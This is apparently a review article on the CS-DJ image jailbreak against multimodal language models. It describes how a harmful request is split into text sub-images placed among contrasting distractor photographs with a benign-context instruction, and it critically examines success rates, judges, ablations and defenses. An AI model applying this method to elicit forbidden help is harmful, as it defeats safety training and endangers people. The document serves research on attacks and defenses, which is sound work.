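# Jailbreaking multimodal language models with many sub-images: the CS-DJ paper and later tests of it

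## Image jailbreaks before 2025 and the distraction hypothesis

A multimodal model, such as GPT-4o, Gemini or the openly available LLaVA, is a large language model that takes both images and text as input. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help anyway. Since 2023, a good deal of jailbreak research has used image inputs, for which refusals turned out to be weaker than for text.

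One method from that research is Contrasting Subimage Distraction Jailbreaking, or CS-DJ. It splits a harmful request into parts and shows them as pictures among unrelated photographs in one composite image. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, and reported an average success rate of 52.40% on four commercial models. They proposed that the complexity of the sub-images that make up the composite defeats safety training, and that what the sub-images show hardly matters. Later studies have questioned this explanation.

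### How an image reaches the language model

Open multimodal models usually have an image encoder, a language model and a small connector between them. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5 processes an image. The system crops the image to a square and cuts it into 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes what the patch shows. The connector maps these vectors into the space where the language model represents words, which yields 576 visual tokens. The language model receives these and the tokens of the written prompt as one sequence, and generates its answer much as it would from plain text.

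LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained together to give matching images and texts similar vectors. CLIP can therefore measure how closely a picture relates to a sentence, and Yang and colleagues use it this way.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, describes a connector that is just a single trainable matrix. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the feature-alignment stage of training updates only the connector, using pairs of images and captions, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The connector learns what images mean from the captions, but not which images call for a refusal.

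### What safety training covers

Safety training is the stage in which developers fine-tune a model on human or AI judgments of its answers, so that it refuses certain kinds of request. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, define a jailbreak against it formally. Let Q be a forbidden request and J(Q) an altered version of it. Then J is a jailbreak if

Pr[answer to J(Q) serves the aim of Q] > Pr[answer to Q serves the aim of Q]

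The definition is comparative. An attack need not work every time, and a model that already answers the plain request leaves little to jailbreak.

To measure this, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, and a judge, either a person or another model, classifies each answer as harmful compliance or not. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge finds a successful jailbreak. The ensemble success rate is the share for which at least one of several attempts succeeds, so it cannot be lower than the rate for any single attempt.

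The papers judge success very differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses Beaver-Dam-7B, an open model trained on human feedback about harmful answers. Yang and colleagues reused both that judge and the 750 test requests. Gong and colleagues reviewed 66,000 answers by hand and counted a request as broken if any of five attempts worked, so their figures are effectively ensemble rates. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Boyuan Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) uses the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores an answer from 0 to 1, and counts 0.5 or more as success.

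Much of the thinking about why safety training fails comes from work on text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, pointed out that pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model can follow inputs it was never trained to refuse. They call this mismatched generalization. Such inputs are out-of-distribution for safety training, meaning unlike the examples used in it, but the model can still understand them because of pretraining. The paper's text-only examples include splitting sensitive words into pieces and writing many random requests in a row, so both components of CS-DJ had a precedent two years earlier.

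Results with blank pictures fit this account fairly well. When Li and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 their requests as text alone, it answered 26.13% of them harmfully. Adding a blank picture raised the rate to 54.13%. Gemini Pro Vision's rate rose from 0% to 23.33%, but GPT-4V's barely changed (4.80% without the picture, 3.87% with it).

The gap persisted in newer models. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave them the same harmful requests once as text and once as text plus image. GPT-5.4-mini refused the mixed form 26.02 percentage points less often, and Gemini-3-Flash 22.12 points less often. Dilution of the request does not seem to explain this, since GPT-5.4-mini itself classified 97% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent.

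Zhang and colleagues then examined the internal representations of four open models and found a boundary past which the models refuse. Harmful text falls on the refusing side, but most harmful multimodal inputs do not. When the researchers artificially pushed multimodal inputs across the boundary, the models refused again, even when the requests were harmless. The models therefore still have the refusal behavior they learned from text, but images often fail to trigger it. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen2-VL, where warning signals from the image weaken as they pass through the network. However, in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations, some stronger models responded more cautiously when they had the image.

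### FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES

Yang and colleagues compare CS-DJ with three older attacks, all of which put the harmful topic in the picture. One of them, FigStep, published by Gong and colleagues in 2023, writes the forbidden request in the image and keeps the text prompt harmless. It succeeded for 82.50% of requests across six open models, compared with 44.80% when the same questions were asked as plain text. Gong and colleagues concluded that visual embeddings are "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the language model's own embeddings. A FigStep variant for GPT-4V and GPT-4o already split the image into harmless-looking segments.

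*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) pairs each request with an image that shows its key phrase as a generated picture, as typed text, or as both. The benchmark has 5,040 such pairs in 13 categories.

HADES, the method of Li and colleagues, moves the harmful keyword from the text into the image. It also adds a generated picture that a language model has revised over several rounds to make it more harmful. For open models, it adds optimized noise as well. Its attack success rate was 90.26% on LLaVA-1.5 and 71.60% on Gemini Pro Vision, but only 15.07% on GPT-4V.

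Both of the later methods depend on what the picture shows. Li and colleagues found that harmful pictures drew out more harmful answers than blank ones did. Liu and colleagues found that unrelated pictures hardly helped. With a random photograph beside the request, attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded about 5.1% and 2.3% of the time in two categories, close to the rates they report for its smaller version with no picture (5.25% and 3.78%). Their explanation was that the safety-trained language model still determines the response when the image is unrelated.

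That result is evidence against the idea that irrelevant pictures always distract a model into compliance. It does not rule out distraction in other setups, because Liu and colleagues left the request in the text, where safety training is strongest, and used one photograph rather than many. The blank-picture result from Li and colleagues supports the distraction idea. They tested the same model family, but with different requests and a different judge.

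### The hypothesis

Yang and colleagues thought that using a single coherent picture makes an attack easier for the model to recognize, because the picture's patches resemble each other and its subject resembles the forbidden topic. They also doubted that image generators could produce anything unfamiliar to models trained on so much data. They proposed adding complexity instead, based on what they called the Distraction Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, complex images make the input tokens more diverse, which "raises the processing burden on MLLMs" (multimodal models), and "this overload can weaken the model's defenses".

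Yang and colleagues start from the premise that safety training has mostly used simple images, and they cite attack papers, including FigStep and HADES, to support it. Such papers can show what gets past a model, but they are weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google trained it on. A safety gap also doesn't require complex images, since a blank square was enough for LLaVA-1.5.

"Processing burden" is harder to define. LLaVA 1.5 turns every picture into 576 tokens, whether it shows a bare wall or twelve photographs, so a busier image requires no extra computation in a model of that design. "Burden" would have to mean something like how hard the image is to interpret.

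The hypothesis also conflates two explanations that should lead to different results in practice. If complex images are missing from safety training, adding them should restore refusals. If they use up some limited capacity, extra training should help less, and more capable models should resist the attack better. Yang and colleagues mention both unfamiliar inputs and overload without choosing between them.

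### Splitting the request and surrounding it

CS-DJ applies the distraction hypothesis in two steps. First, a small helper language model splits the request into sub-questions, each covering one aspect or intermediate step, and the method renders each sub-question as an image of text. Second, the method adds distractors, which are photographs that carry no part of the request. It picks them one at a time from a pool of 10,000, each time choosing the photograph with the lowest combined CLIP similarity to the request and the distractors already picked. A harmless written instruction accompanies the composite image of these sub-images.

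Yang and colleagues call splitting the request "structured distraction" and adding photographs "visual-enhanced distraction," but the two would work in different ways. In the default setup, only three of the twelve sub-images carry the request, and the other nine are photographs meant to distract. Splitting could work even without the photographs, because none of the three text sub-images states the whole request and the model may fail to detect the intent. The photographs would have to weaken refusal while adding nothing to the request, which they might do even if the request stayed in one piece.

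Fragmenting a request may also succeed because the sub-questions can be milder than the original, which has little to do with attention. Showing the parts as pictures, a technique inherited from FigStep, is another possible factor. These factors and distraction could contribute in almost any proportion to a high success rate for the complete method, so the case for distraction has to rest on experiments that change one factor at a time.

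### Distraction Distance and "semantic OOD"

To measure how distracting a set of pictures is, Yang and colleagues define the Distraction Distance. CLIP encodes the request and each distractor as a vector, v₁ to v_N, and the measure adds up the distances between them:

DL = Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖₂

The double bars stand for straight-line (L2) distance. The sum excludes the text sub-images, so the measure does not reflect how the request was split.

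Distraction Distance is a sum rather than an average, so it grows with the number of pictures. The request and k distractors give N = k + 1 vectors and N(N − 1) terms, counting each pair in both directions. Three distractors give 12 terms and nine give 90, so the total would be 7.5 times as large even if the added photographs were, on average, no more different from one another than the first three. With no distractors, the distance is zero by construction because the request is the only vector. If an experiment varies the number of pictures and success rises with Distraction Distance, this shows only that success rose with the count. The measure is more informative when the count stays fixed and only the choice of pictures changes.

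The link between the number of sub-images and attack success is disputed. In *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that success typically peaks at a mild setting. Boyuan Chen and colleagues detected no effect of the number of image regions after correcting their test.

The supplement to *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* attempts a theoretical justification of the hypothesis. It argues that diverse and mutually inconsistent sub-images disrupt the model's attention and lead to "semantic OOD" (out-of-distribution). An input x is semantically OOD if f(x) ∈ C, where f(x) is the model's output and C is the set of undesired outputs, which includes harmful content, off-topic responses and unjustified refusals.

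The supplement presents this as following OOD detection in image classification, but that field defines OOD differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (a different Yang), counts an input as out-of-distribution if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. This doesn't depend on how the model responds, since a classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly or mislabel a familiar one.

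Under the supplement's definition neither can happen, and the term can no longer explain a model's answers. Saying that GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to a composite image because the image was semantically OOD only repeats that the answer was undesired. A plainly worded harmful request, of the kind common in safety training data, would count as semantically OOD whenever a weak model answered it, while a bizarre collage that the model rightly refused would not.

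Distraction Distance avoids this circularity because it depends only on the inputs. Yang and colleagues propose it as an estimate of how semantically OOD an input is, because outsiders cannot measure this directly in closed models. The estimate has an advantage over the definition because it could turn out to be wrong. They describe the theory as "still in development".

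## What Yang et al. measured in 2025

Yang and colleagues tested CS-DJ on four commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini-1.5-Flash. They used 750 harmful requests from Li and colleagues, who had GPT-4 produce 50 keywords in each of five categories (violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse) and then created three requests per keyword. The three requests for each keyword cover nearly the same subject, so the set provides less information than 750 unrelated requests would.

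Yang and colleagues sent every request to every model six times with CS-DJ and six times with HADES, the main baseline. For each CS-DJ run, they drew a new random pool of 10,000 photographs to choose distractors from. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.1 for the GPT models and 0.2 for Gemini. They used Beaver-Dam-7B to classify which answers were harmful.

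### Success rates on the four models

The ensemble rates below are for all six attempts together. All figures are percentages.

| Model | CS-DJ, success rate | CS-DJ, ensemble rate | HADES, success rate | HADES, ensemble rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.80 | 77.20 | 6.08 | 12.00 |
| GPT-4o | 42.24 | 65.86 | 5.51 | 10.13 |
| GPT-4V | 45.44 | 71.86 | 20.33 | 45.06 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 64.11 | 81.46 | 9.20 | 14.79 |
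| Mean | 52.40 | 74.10 | 10.28 | 20.50 |

CS-DJ beat HADES on every model and in every category. Yang and colleagues concluded that distracting a model works better than showing it harmful pictures. However, CS-DJ also splits the request and uses a different written instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the distractors contributed.

HADES had also become much less effective. Its success rate was 71.60% on Gemini Pro Vision in the original tests, but 9.20% on Gemini-1.5-Flash, which took that model's place in these tests after Google retired it. Among the OpenAI models, HADES did far worse on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-4V, while CS-DJ did about equally well on both. OpenAI may have trained its newer models to resist harmful pictures, but the experiment didn't test this.

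Success rates varied more between request categories than between models. Averaged over the four models, CS-DJ succeeded on 79% of financial requests, 69% of privacy requests and 65% of violence requests, but only 30% of self-harm and 19% of animal-abuse requests. This pattern probably has little to do with composite images, because when Li and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the same requests as plain text, self-harm (10%) and animal abuse (22%) also had the lowest rates and financial crime (40%) had the highest.

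### What six attempts reveal

The gap between the success rate and the ensemble rate shows how evenly the successes are spread. Suppose that all requests are equally hard and that attempts are independent, each succeeding with probability p. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

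1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.524 and K = 6, the formula gives 1 − 0.476⁶ ≈ 0.988, so about 99% of requests should have succeeded at least once in six attempts. Only 74.1% did, and those requests succeeded in about 71% of attempts on average (52.4 divided by 74.1). Failures therefore cluster on certain requests, and trying again helps much less than the average success rate would suggest.

Differences between categories explain only some of the clustering. For GPT-4o, applying the formula to the overall success rate gives a predicted ensemble rate of 96%. Applying it to each category separately and averaging the results lowers the prediction to 85%, still well above the observed 65.86%. Animal-abuse requests, for example, had a success rate of 15.33%, which gives a predicted ensemble rate of 63%, but the observed rate was 35.33%, so some of these requests must be much harder than others.

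Ensemble rates also need a baseline with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of a set of plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. HADES is a fair baseline for CS-DJ in this respect because it also had six attempts. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the plain requests, although repetition at a temperature of 0.1 would probably have raised the success rate less than at a high temperature.

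### How much depends on the judge

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Beaver-Dam-7B to classify question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe across 14 kinds of harm. The training answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, and averaged 61 words. Yang and colleagues let the GPT models write up to 1,000 tokens and Gemini up to 2,048, so the judge often had to assess much longer answers than those it was trained on. Ji and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers more closely than their classifier did, and they list animal abuse as underrepresented in their data. The low rate for animal abuse could therefore be partly due to harmful answers that the judge missed.

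A classifier of this type detects harmful content, which isn't quite the same as detecting help with the request. Mu (2026) makes this distinction in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* and compares six other judges with human labels. On a set of answers that excluded outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge had a precision of 64.7%, so human labelers rejected more than a third of the answers it counted as jailbreaks. Such false positives raise the attack success rate.

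Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the combined panel of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If Beaver-Dam-7B had the same error rates, a measured 52.4% would correspond to a true rate of about 32%. Yang and colleagues report no human check of Beaver-Dam-7B, so its error rates on CS-DJ answers could be lower or higher. Measured rates of 3% to 6% in some of their baselines show that it seldom mistakes a refusal for compliance. Vague or partial answers are harder to classify, and CS-DJ may produce more of them.

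The success rates of 52.40% and 74.10% are therefore less reliable than the differences between versions of CS-DJ on a single model, where the same judge mostly scores the same kind of answer. The distraction hypothesis depends on those differences.

### Splitting the request

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on individual components with GPT-4o, using all 750 requests once per setup. These are the results for the pictures:

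| Composite image shown to GPT-4o | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole request as one text image | 3.20 |
| Request split into three text sub-images | 18.80 |
| Split into six | 29.86 |
| Split into nine | 27.46 |
| Three text sub-images and nine images of random noise | 20.00 |
| Three text sub-images and one similar photograph, shown nine times | 24.66 |
| Three text sub-images and nine similar photographs | 32.53 |
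| Three text sub-images and nine contrasting photographs (the default) | 43.73 |

Turning the request into a picture had almost no effect on its own. Splitting it into three parts raised the success rate by 15.60 points without any distractors, and using six parts added another 11.06. Yang and colleagues attribute this to "structured distraction", in which several tasks compete for the model's attention. A simpler explanation fits equally well: the parts are milder than the whole request. They did not send GPT-4o the same sub-questions as ordinary text, which would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

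Yang et al. suggest that nine parts may have done worse than six because the task became too complex, the model misread the text, or the many parts gave away the original intent. The drop may also be due to chance, since it is 2.4 points and the margin of error for a comparison of this size is about 4.6 points.

The experiments also do not include a condition with the whole request among nine photographs, which would test whether distractors can weaken refusal when the harmful intent is easy to see. Without that test, the 24.93 points that the photographs added to the three-part version could depend on the request already being split up.

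### Adding distractors

Three contrasting photographs raised the success rate from 18.80% to 31.60%, and nine raised it to 43.73%, so the first three accounted for about half of the increase. Going from nine to twelve added little. Three text sub-images with three photographs did about as well as six text sub-images without any (29.86%), so with six sub-images in total, it made no clear difference whether the extra three carried parts of the request.

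The number of sub-images can't be the whole explanation, though, because nine images of random noise raised the rate by only 1.2 points, well within the 4-point margin of error. The noise images filled the same places as the photographs, so this control is also evidence against the idea that any crowded image will work, or that the text sub-images only need to take up a smaller part of the picture.

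It also makes "complexity" harder to define. Random noise is very complex in the usual technical sense, because its pixels are unpredictable and it compresses badly, but Yang and colleagues class it as low in "information complexity" because it shows nothing recognizable. They must therefore be using "complexity" to mean something like a variety of recognizable things, which is at least partly a matter of content. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that success depends on the complexity of the sub-images and not on their content.

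### Similar and contrasting photographs

The comparison between nine similar and nine contrasting photographs is the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis, because the number of sub-images stays the same. Contrasting photographs did 11.20 points better. Both figures come from single runs, so chance is a possible explanation, but the sampling error is easy to estimate. A rate p measured on n requests has a standard error of

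√(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 750, the standard errors are 1.81 points for the contrasting photographs and 1.71 for the similar ones. The standard error of the difference is √(1.81² + 1.71²) ≈ 2.49 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4.9 points. The gap between the two sets is more than twice that margin.

This margin is somewhat too narrow because the requests come in groups of three per keyword. In the worst case, all three requests in a group would always succeed or fail together, so there would be only 250 independent cases and the margin would be about 8.5 points, still less than 11.20. A request-by-request comparison would probably be more precise because GPT-4o received the same 750 requests in both setups, but the paper gives only totals. An unusual draw of photographs is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the single-run rate of 43.73% is close to the six-run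 average of 42.24% for the same default setup.

The choice of photographs almost certainly matters, but the experiment can't show which of their properties matters. The contrasting photographs are chosen to be unlike the request and unlike each other. The similar photographs presumably come from reversing that rule, which changes both properties at once and may also change the colors, the amount of detail, the number of objects and whether people appear.

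Resemblance to the request is a particular problem for the hypothesis. Photographs that resemble a harmful request may show weapons or injured animals, which could alert the model to the topic. Contrasting photographs would then do better because they don't reveal the request, whether or not they distract the model, and content would again matter. But related pictures may not have this effect. Li and colleagues found that harmful pictures made several models, including GPT-4V, more likely to comply than blank ones did.

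In one setup, Yang and colleagues showed the single most similar photograph nine times, so the distractors resembled the request but did not differ from each other. Replacing the copies with nine different similar photographs raised success from 24.66% to 32.53%. This 7.87-point gain is some evidence that variety raises success, and it is better evidence than the larger gap between similar and contrasting photographs because resemblance to the request stayed high in both setups. Yang and colleagues did not test an unrelated photograph repeated nine times, which would have completed the comparison by removing the resemblance without adding variety.

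### How Distraction Distance behaved

For the three setups with nine photographs, Yang and colleagues report these values of the Distraction Distance, their CLIP-based sum of distances among the request and the distractors:

| Distractors | Distraction Distance | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One similar photograph, nine times | 399.08 | 24.66 |
| Nine similar photographs | 1378.77 | 32.53 |
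| Nine contrasting photographs | 1878.83 | 43.73 |

Success rises with distance, as the hypothesis predicts, but not in proportion. The first step adds 980 units of distance and 7.87 points of success, while the second adds 500 units and 11.20 points.

The first value is low mostly because the nine copies of a photograph are identical, so 72 of the 90 distances in the sum are zero. The other 18 are distances between the request and the copies, and they average about 22. For nine contrasting photographs, the average over all 90 distances is about 21. By this measure, a request is therefore farther from the photograph most similar to it than the two items in a typical pair from the contrasting setup are from each other. This is probably because CLIP tends to place texts and images in separate regions, so even a closely matching text and image are some way apart.

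The size of these averages also shows that Yang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to unit length, since two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 units apart. Distraction Distance therefore depends partly on the vectors' lengths. The cosine similarity used to select the photographs ignores length, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as Distraction Distance.

Yang and colleagues concede that the measure tracks the success rate only when one factor varies at a time, such as the number of photographs or the way of choosing them. Three contrasting photographs, for example, produce only 12 terms, which would total roughly 250 if the photographs lie about as far apart as the nine do. The repeated photograph has a much higher total, 399, but a lower success rate (24.66% against 31.60%). The smaller number of terms is enough to explain this mismatch. Yang and colleagues instead suggest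 that CLIP may represent meaning differently from GPT-4o, which may also be true.

### The written instruction

The text that accompanies the image matters about as much as the choice of photographs. With the default composite image, an instruction that only set the task had a success rate of 32.00%. Adding a harmless context for the task raised it to 39.73%, and adding a remark about the other pictures raised it further to 43.73%. The total gain of 11.73 points is slightly larger than the gain from replacing similar photographs with contrasting ones.

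Only the remark about the other pictures is meant to draw attention to the distractors. Its gain of 4.00 points is within the margin of error of about 5 points. The context sentence had the clearer effect. It gives the request an innocent setting, which is a familiar technique from text jailbreaks and doesn't depend on visual complexity.

### Other baselines and an open model

Yang and colleagues also ran FigStep and MM-SafetyBench once each on GPT-4o. FigStep succeeded for 3.73% of requests and MM-SafetyBench for 5.86%, compared with 43.73% for CS-DJ. FigStep's rate is almost the same as the 3.20% measured when the whole request was shown as one text image, which makes sense because both methods put the complete request in a picture. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they used the FigStep variant that cuts the image into segments, which would have been a closer comparison to CS-DJ.

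CS-DJ's advantage over HADES was smaller on an open model, LLaVA-OneVision-Chat-7B, where CS-DJ succeeded for 55.87% of requests and HADES for 48.80%. The 7.07-point difference is larger than the ordinary margin of about 5 points, but it would fall within the margin if the three requests for each keyword always succeeded or failed together. In the privacy category the two methods were nearly equal (65.33% and 64.67%). Yang and colleagues take the high rate for HADES as a sign that commercial models have had more effective safety training. They give no rate for the plain requests, so some of the 55.87% may be requests that this model would have answered anyway.

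### Attention maps

The only evidence about what happens inside a model also comes from LLaVA-OneVision. Yang and colleagues compared its attention maps, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of an image, for one HADES image and one CS-DJ composite. The maps were taken as the model generated the first token of its answer. Attention concentrated on the harmful content in the HADES image but was more spread out in the CS-DJ composite. They took this difference as support for the role of distraction.

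One pair of pictures is very weak evidence, and the result would be likely even if the hypothesis were false, because a composite with twelve separate sub-images has more places to attend to than a picture of one subject. The maps also don't connect spread-out attention with compliance, since the model might attend to the composite in the same way when it refuses. A better test would measure the spread over many composites and compare those that the model refused with those that it answered. Even then, the result would apply to an open model on which CS-DJ had only a small advantage over HADES. The component experiments were all on GPT-4o, whose attention outsiders can't inspect.

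## Later success rates and tests of defenses

Three research groups have since tested CS-DJ on other models. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran it alongside other attacks on a new set of requests covering 50 kinds of harm. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Yihang Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own variant, with the original 750 requests and 300 from the HEx-PHI collection. Boyuan Chen and colleagues used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, which also supplied their scoring rubric.

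The table gives success rates in percent, not ensemble rates. A dash means that the group reports no rate for that model.

| Model | Jia and colleagues | Yihang Chen and colleagues | Yihang Chen and colleagues | Boyuan Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Requests* | *Own set* | *Original 750* | *HEx-PHI* | *StrongREJECT* |
| *Judge* | *Three scores* | *Beaver-Dam-7B* | *Beaver-Dam-7B* | *StrongREJECT rubric* |
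| GPT-4o | 23.00 | – | – | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 46.80 | 44.67 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 56.00 | 45.00 | – |
| GPT-5 | 9.73 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.27 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | – | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.00 | 40.53 | 41.00 | – |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash | 47.53 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 23.40 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | – | 34.40 | 27.33 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 38.53 | 34.33 | 29 |
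| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.07 | 56.27 | 45.33 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | – | – | – | 60 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 21.60 | – | – | – |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 30.93 | – | – | 84 |
| Kimi-VL | 39.47 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 25.60 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.00 | – | – | – |

### Comparison with the original rates

Yihang Chen and colleagues came closest to a direct replication in their test of GPT-4o-mini, which kept the original requests, judge and temperature. They measured a success rate of 46.80% for CS-DJ, compared with 57.80% in the original tests. One run of 750 requests has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the drop is probably not due to chance. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, or the teams may have used different photographs or limits on answer length. The rate for HADES also fell slightly, from 6.08% to 4.13%, which left CS-DJ more than 40 points ahead.

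On GPT-4o-mini, self-harm and animal abuse again had much lower success rates than the other three categories. On Qwen3-VL-30B, CS-DJ succeeded for 66.67% of animal-abuse requests, almost as many as for financial crime (68.67%). Beaver-Dam-7B judged both models' answers, so it can recognize harmful answers about animals. The low rates on GPT models are therefore probably not only due to the judge missing harmful answers.

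For GPT-4o, the later rates of 23% and 28% are well below the original 42.24%, but neither group kept the original requests or judge. Beaver-Dam-7B only classifies an answer as safe or unsafe. Jia and colleagues score each answer for harmfulness (H, from 1 to 10), for how well it fulfills the request (A, from 1 to 5) and for detail (D, from 1 to 5). They count a success only if

H ≥ 3, A ≥ 3 and D ≥ 3

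A harmful but vague answer fails this test, as does a detailed answer to a different question. The StrongREJECT rubric is also stricter than Beaver-Dam-7B, because it scores refusals as zero and rates other answers by how specific and convincing they are.

The judge seems to affect the other models' success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same rate on both request sets with Beaver-Dam-7B, but its rate was about nine points lower with the three-score rule. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B also had their lowest rates under the stricter judges. The choice of requests can matter just as much. With the same judge, the rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-VL-30B were each about 11 points lower on HEx-PHI than on the original requests. Small differences in how a team builds the composite image may also affect the rates. On Gemma-3-4B, Boyuan Chen and colleagues found a 19-point gap between two versions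 that differed mainly in how they fitted the photographs into their places.

The two stricter judges can also produce different results. The success rate against GLM-4.1V-Thinking was 84% in one test and 30.93% in the other. In the second test, the model's answers averaged 4.37 for harmfulness and 3.20 for detail, both above the thresholds, but only 2.72 for fulfilling the request. This may be because the model answered the separate parts of a request without producing what the whole request asked for. The averages can't confirm this because they don't show how each answer scored on all three measures.

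Boyuan Chen and colleagues compared their judge with a human annotator on 250 answers, many of them borderline, and the two agreed on 80%. Those answers came from FigStep variants, so the judge's accuracy on CS-DJ answers could differ. A second automatic judge gave success rates that differed from the first judge's by up to 18 points on the same variants. A gap of five or ten points between two studies is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

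### Differences between models

Boyuan Chen and colleagues measured a baseline that the original tests lacked. They sent the plain requests to the same five models and got success rates of 1.3% for GPT-4o, 0.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 6.7% for Gemma-3-4B and 8.6% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Few of the CS-DJ successes can therefore have come from requests that the models would have answered anyway.

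CS-DJ works on some models that resist other attacks, most notably Anthropic's, though it isn't the strongest attack overall. Boyuan Chen and colleagues tried five attack configurations on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CS-DJ succeeded for 32% of requests, and none of the others exceeded 3%. Jia and colleagues tested eight attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, and CS-DJ again had the highest success rate. The next highest was 7.53% for MML, which disguises the request by transforming it and tells the model how to recover it. On GPT-4o, however, MML succeeded for 56.60% of requests and CS-DJ for 23.00%.

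The Claude rates may also reflect filters outside the model. Boyuan Chen and colleagues checked the logs for versions of CS-DJ with other distractors and found that Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error or an empty answer. This happened for 4% of composites with ordinary photographs, 42% of those with generated scenes related to the request, and all 313 with random noise. The zero success rate on the noise composites is therefore not evidence that the model refused them. The logs don't show why the interface blocked any of the composites.

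CS-DJ had a 0% success rate against LLaVA-1.5, but this is weak evidence that the model is safe, since FigStep succeeded against it for 15.47% of the requests that Jia and colleagues used. More likely, LLaVA-1.5 can't do the task. It divides the whole image into 576 patches, so each of the twelve sub-images gets only about 48, and it then has to read the text and follow an instruction with several parts.

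Among the open Qwen3-VL models, the attack's success rate on the original requests rose with size, from 34.40% for the 4B model to 38.53% for the 8B and 56.27% for the 30B. If CS-DJ worked by overloading models, the rate should have fallen with size, but these models aren't directly comparable because the largest uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o and had a much lower rate, but its safety training is also newer. These results fit a simpler account in which a model needs some ability before CS-DJ can work on it, and beyond that point its resistance depends mostly on safety training.

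### Defenses on GPT-4o

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to test 13 defenses that work from outside the model. The table shows the percentage success rates of three attacks against each defense.

| Defense | Type | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 |
| JailGuard | Altered copies of the input | 3.13 | 9.13 | 56.13 |
| CIDER | Image-text similarity | 3.20 | 9.20 | 55.47 |
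| Uniguard | Input purification | 3.53 | 6.33 | 49.53 |
| AdaShield-S | Added safety prompt | 9.07 | 1.27 | 37.93 |
| DPS | Partial views of the image | 10.47 | 3.13 | 42.13 |
| ECSO | Image replaced by text | 13.20 | 8.27 | 27.47 |
| MLLM-Protector | Output filter | 14.87 | 4.60 | 0.27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output filter | 18.40 | 8.53 | 19.93 |
| QGuard | Guard classifier | 18.67 | 2.60 | 0.13 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Guard classifier | 19.07 | 8.47 | 55.60 |
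| ShieldLM | Output filter | 21.07 | 9.07 | 56.27 |
| LlavaGuard | Guard classifier | 21.40 | 9.20 | 56.27 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard classifier | 21.60 | 9.40 | 55.67 |

CS-DJ had its lowest success rates against JailGuard, CIDER and Uniguard. JailGuard makes altered copies of an input and compares the model's answers to them, on the theory that jailbreaks are fragile and small changes will make the answers diverge. CIDER checks for shifts in the similarity between the image and the text. Uniguard modifies the input to neutralize adversarial content before the model receives it. The order of the three is not meaningful. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 1,500 requests, in which case JailGuard and CIDER would differ by a single success.

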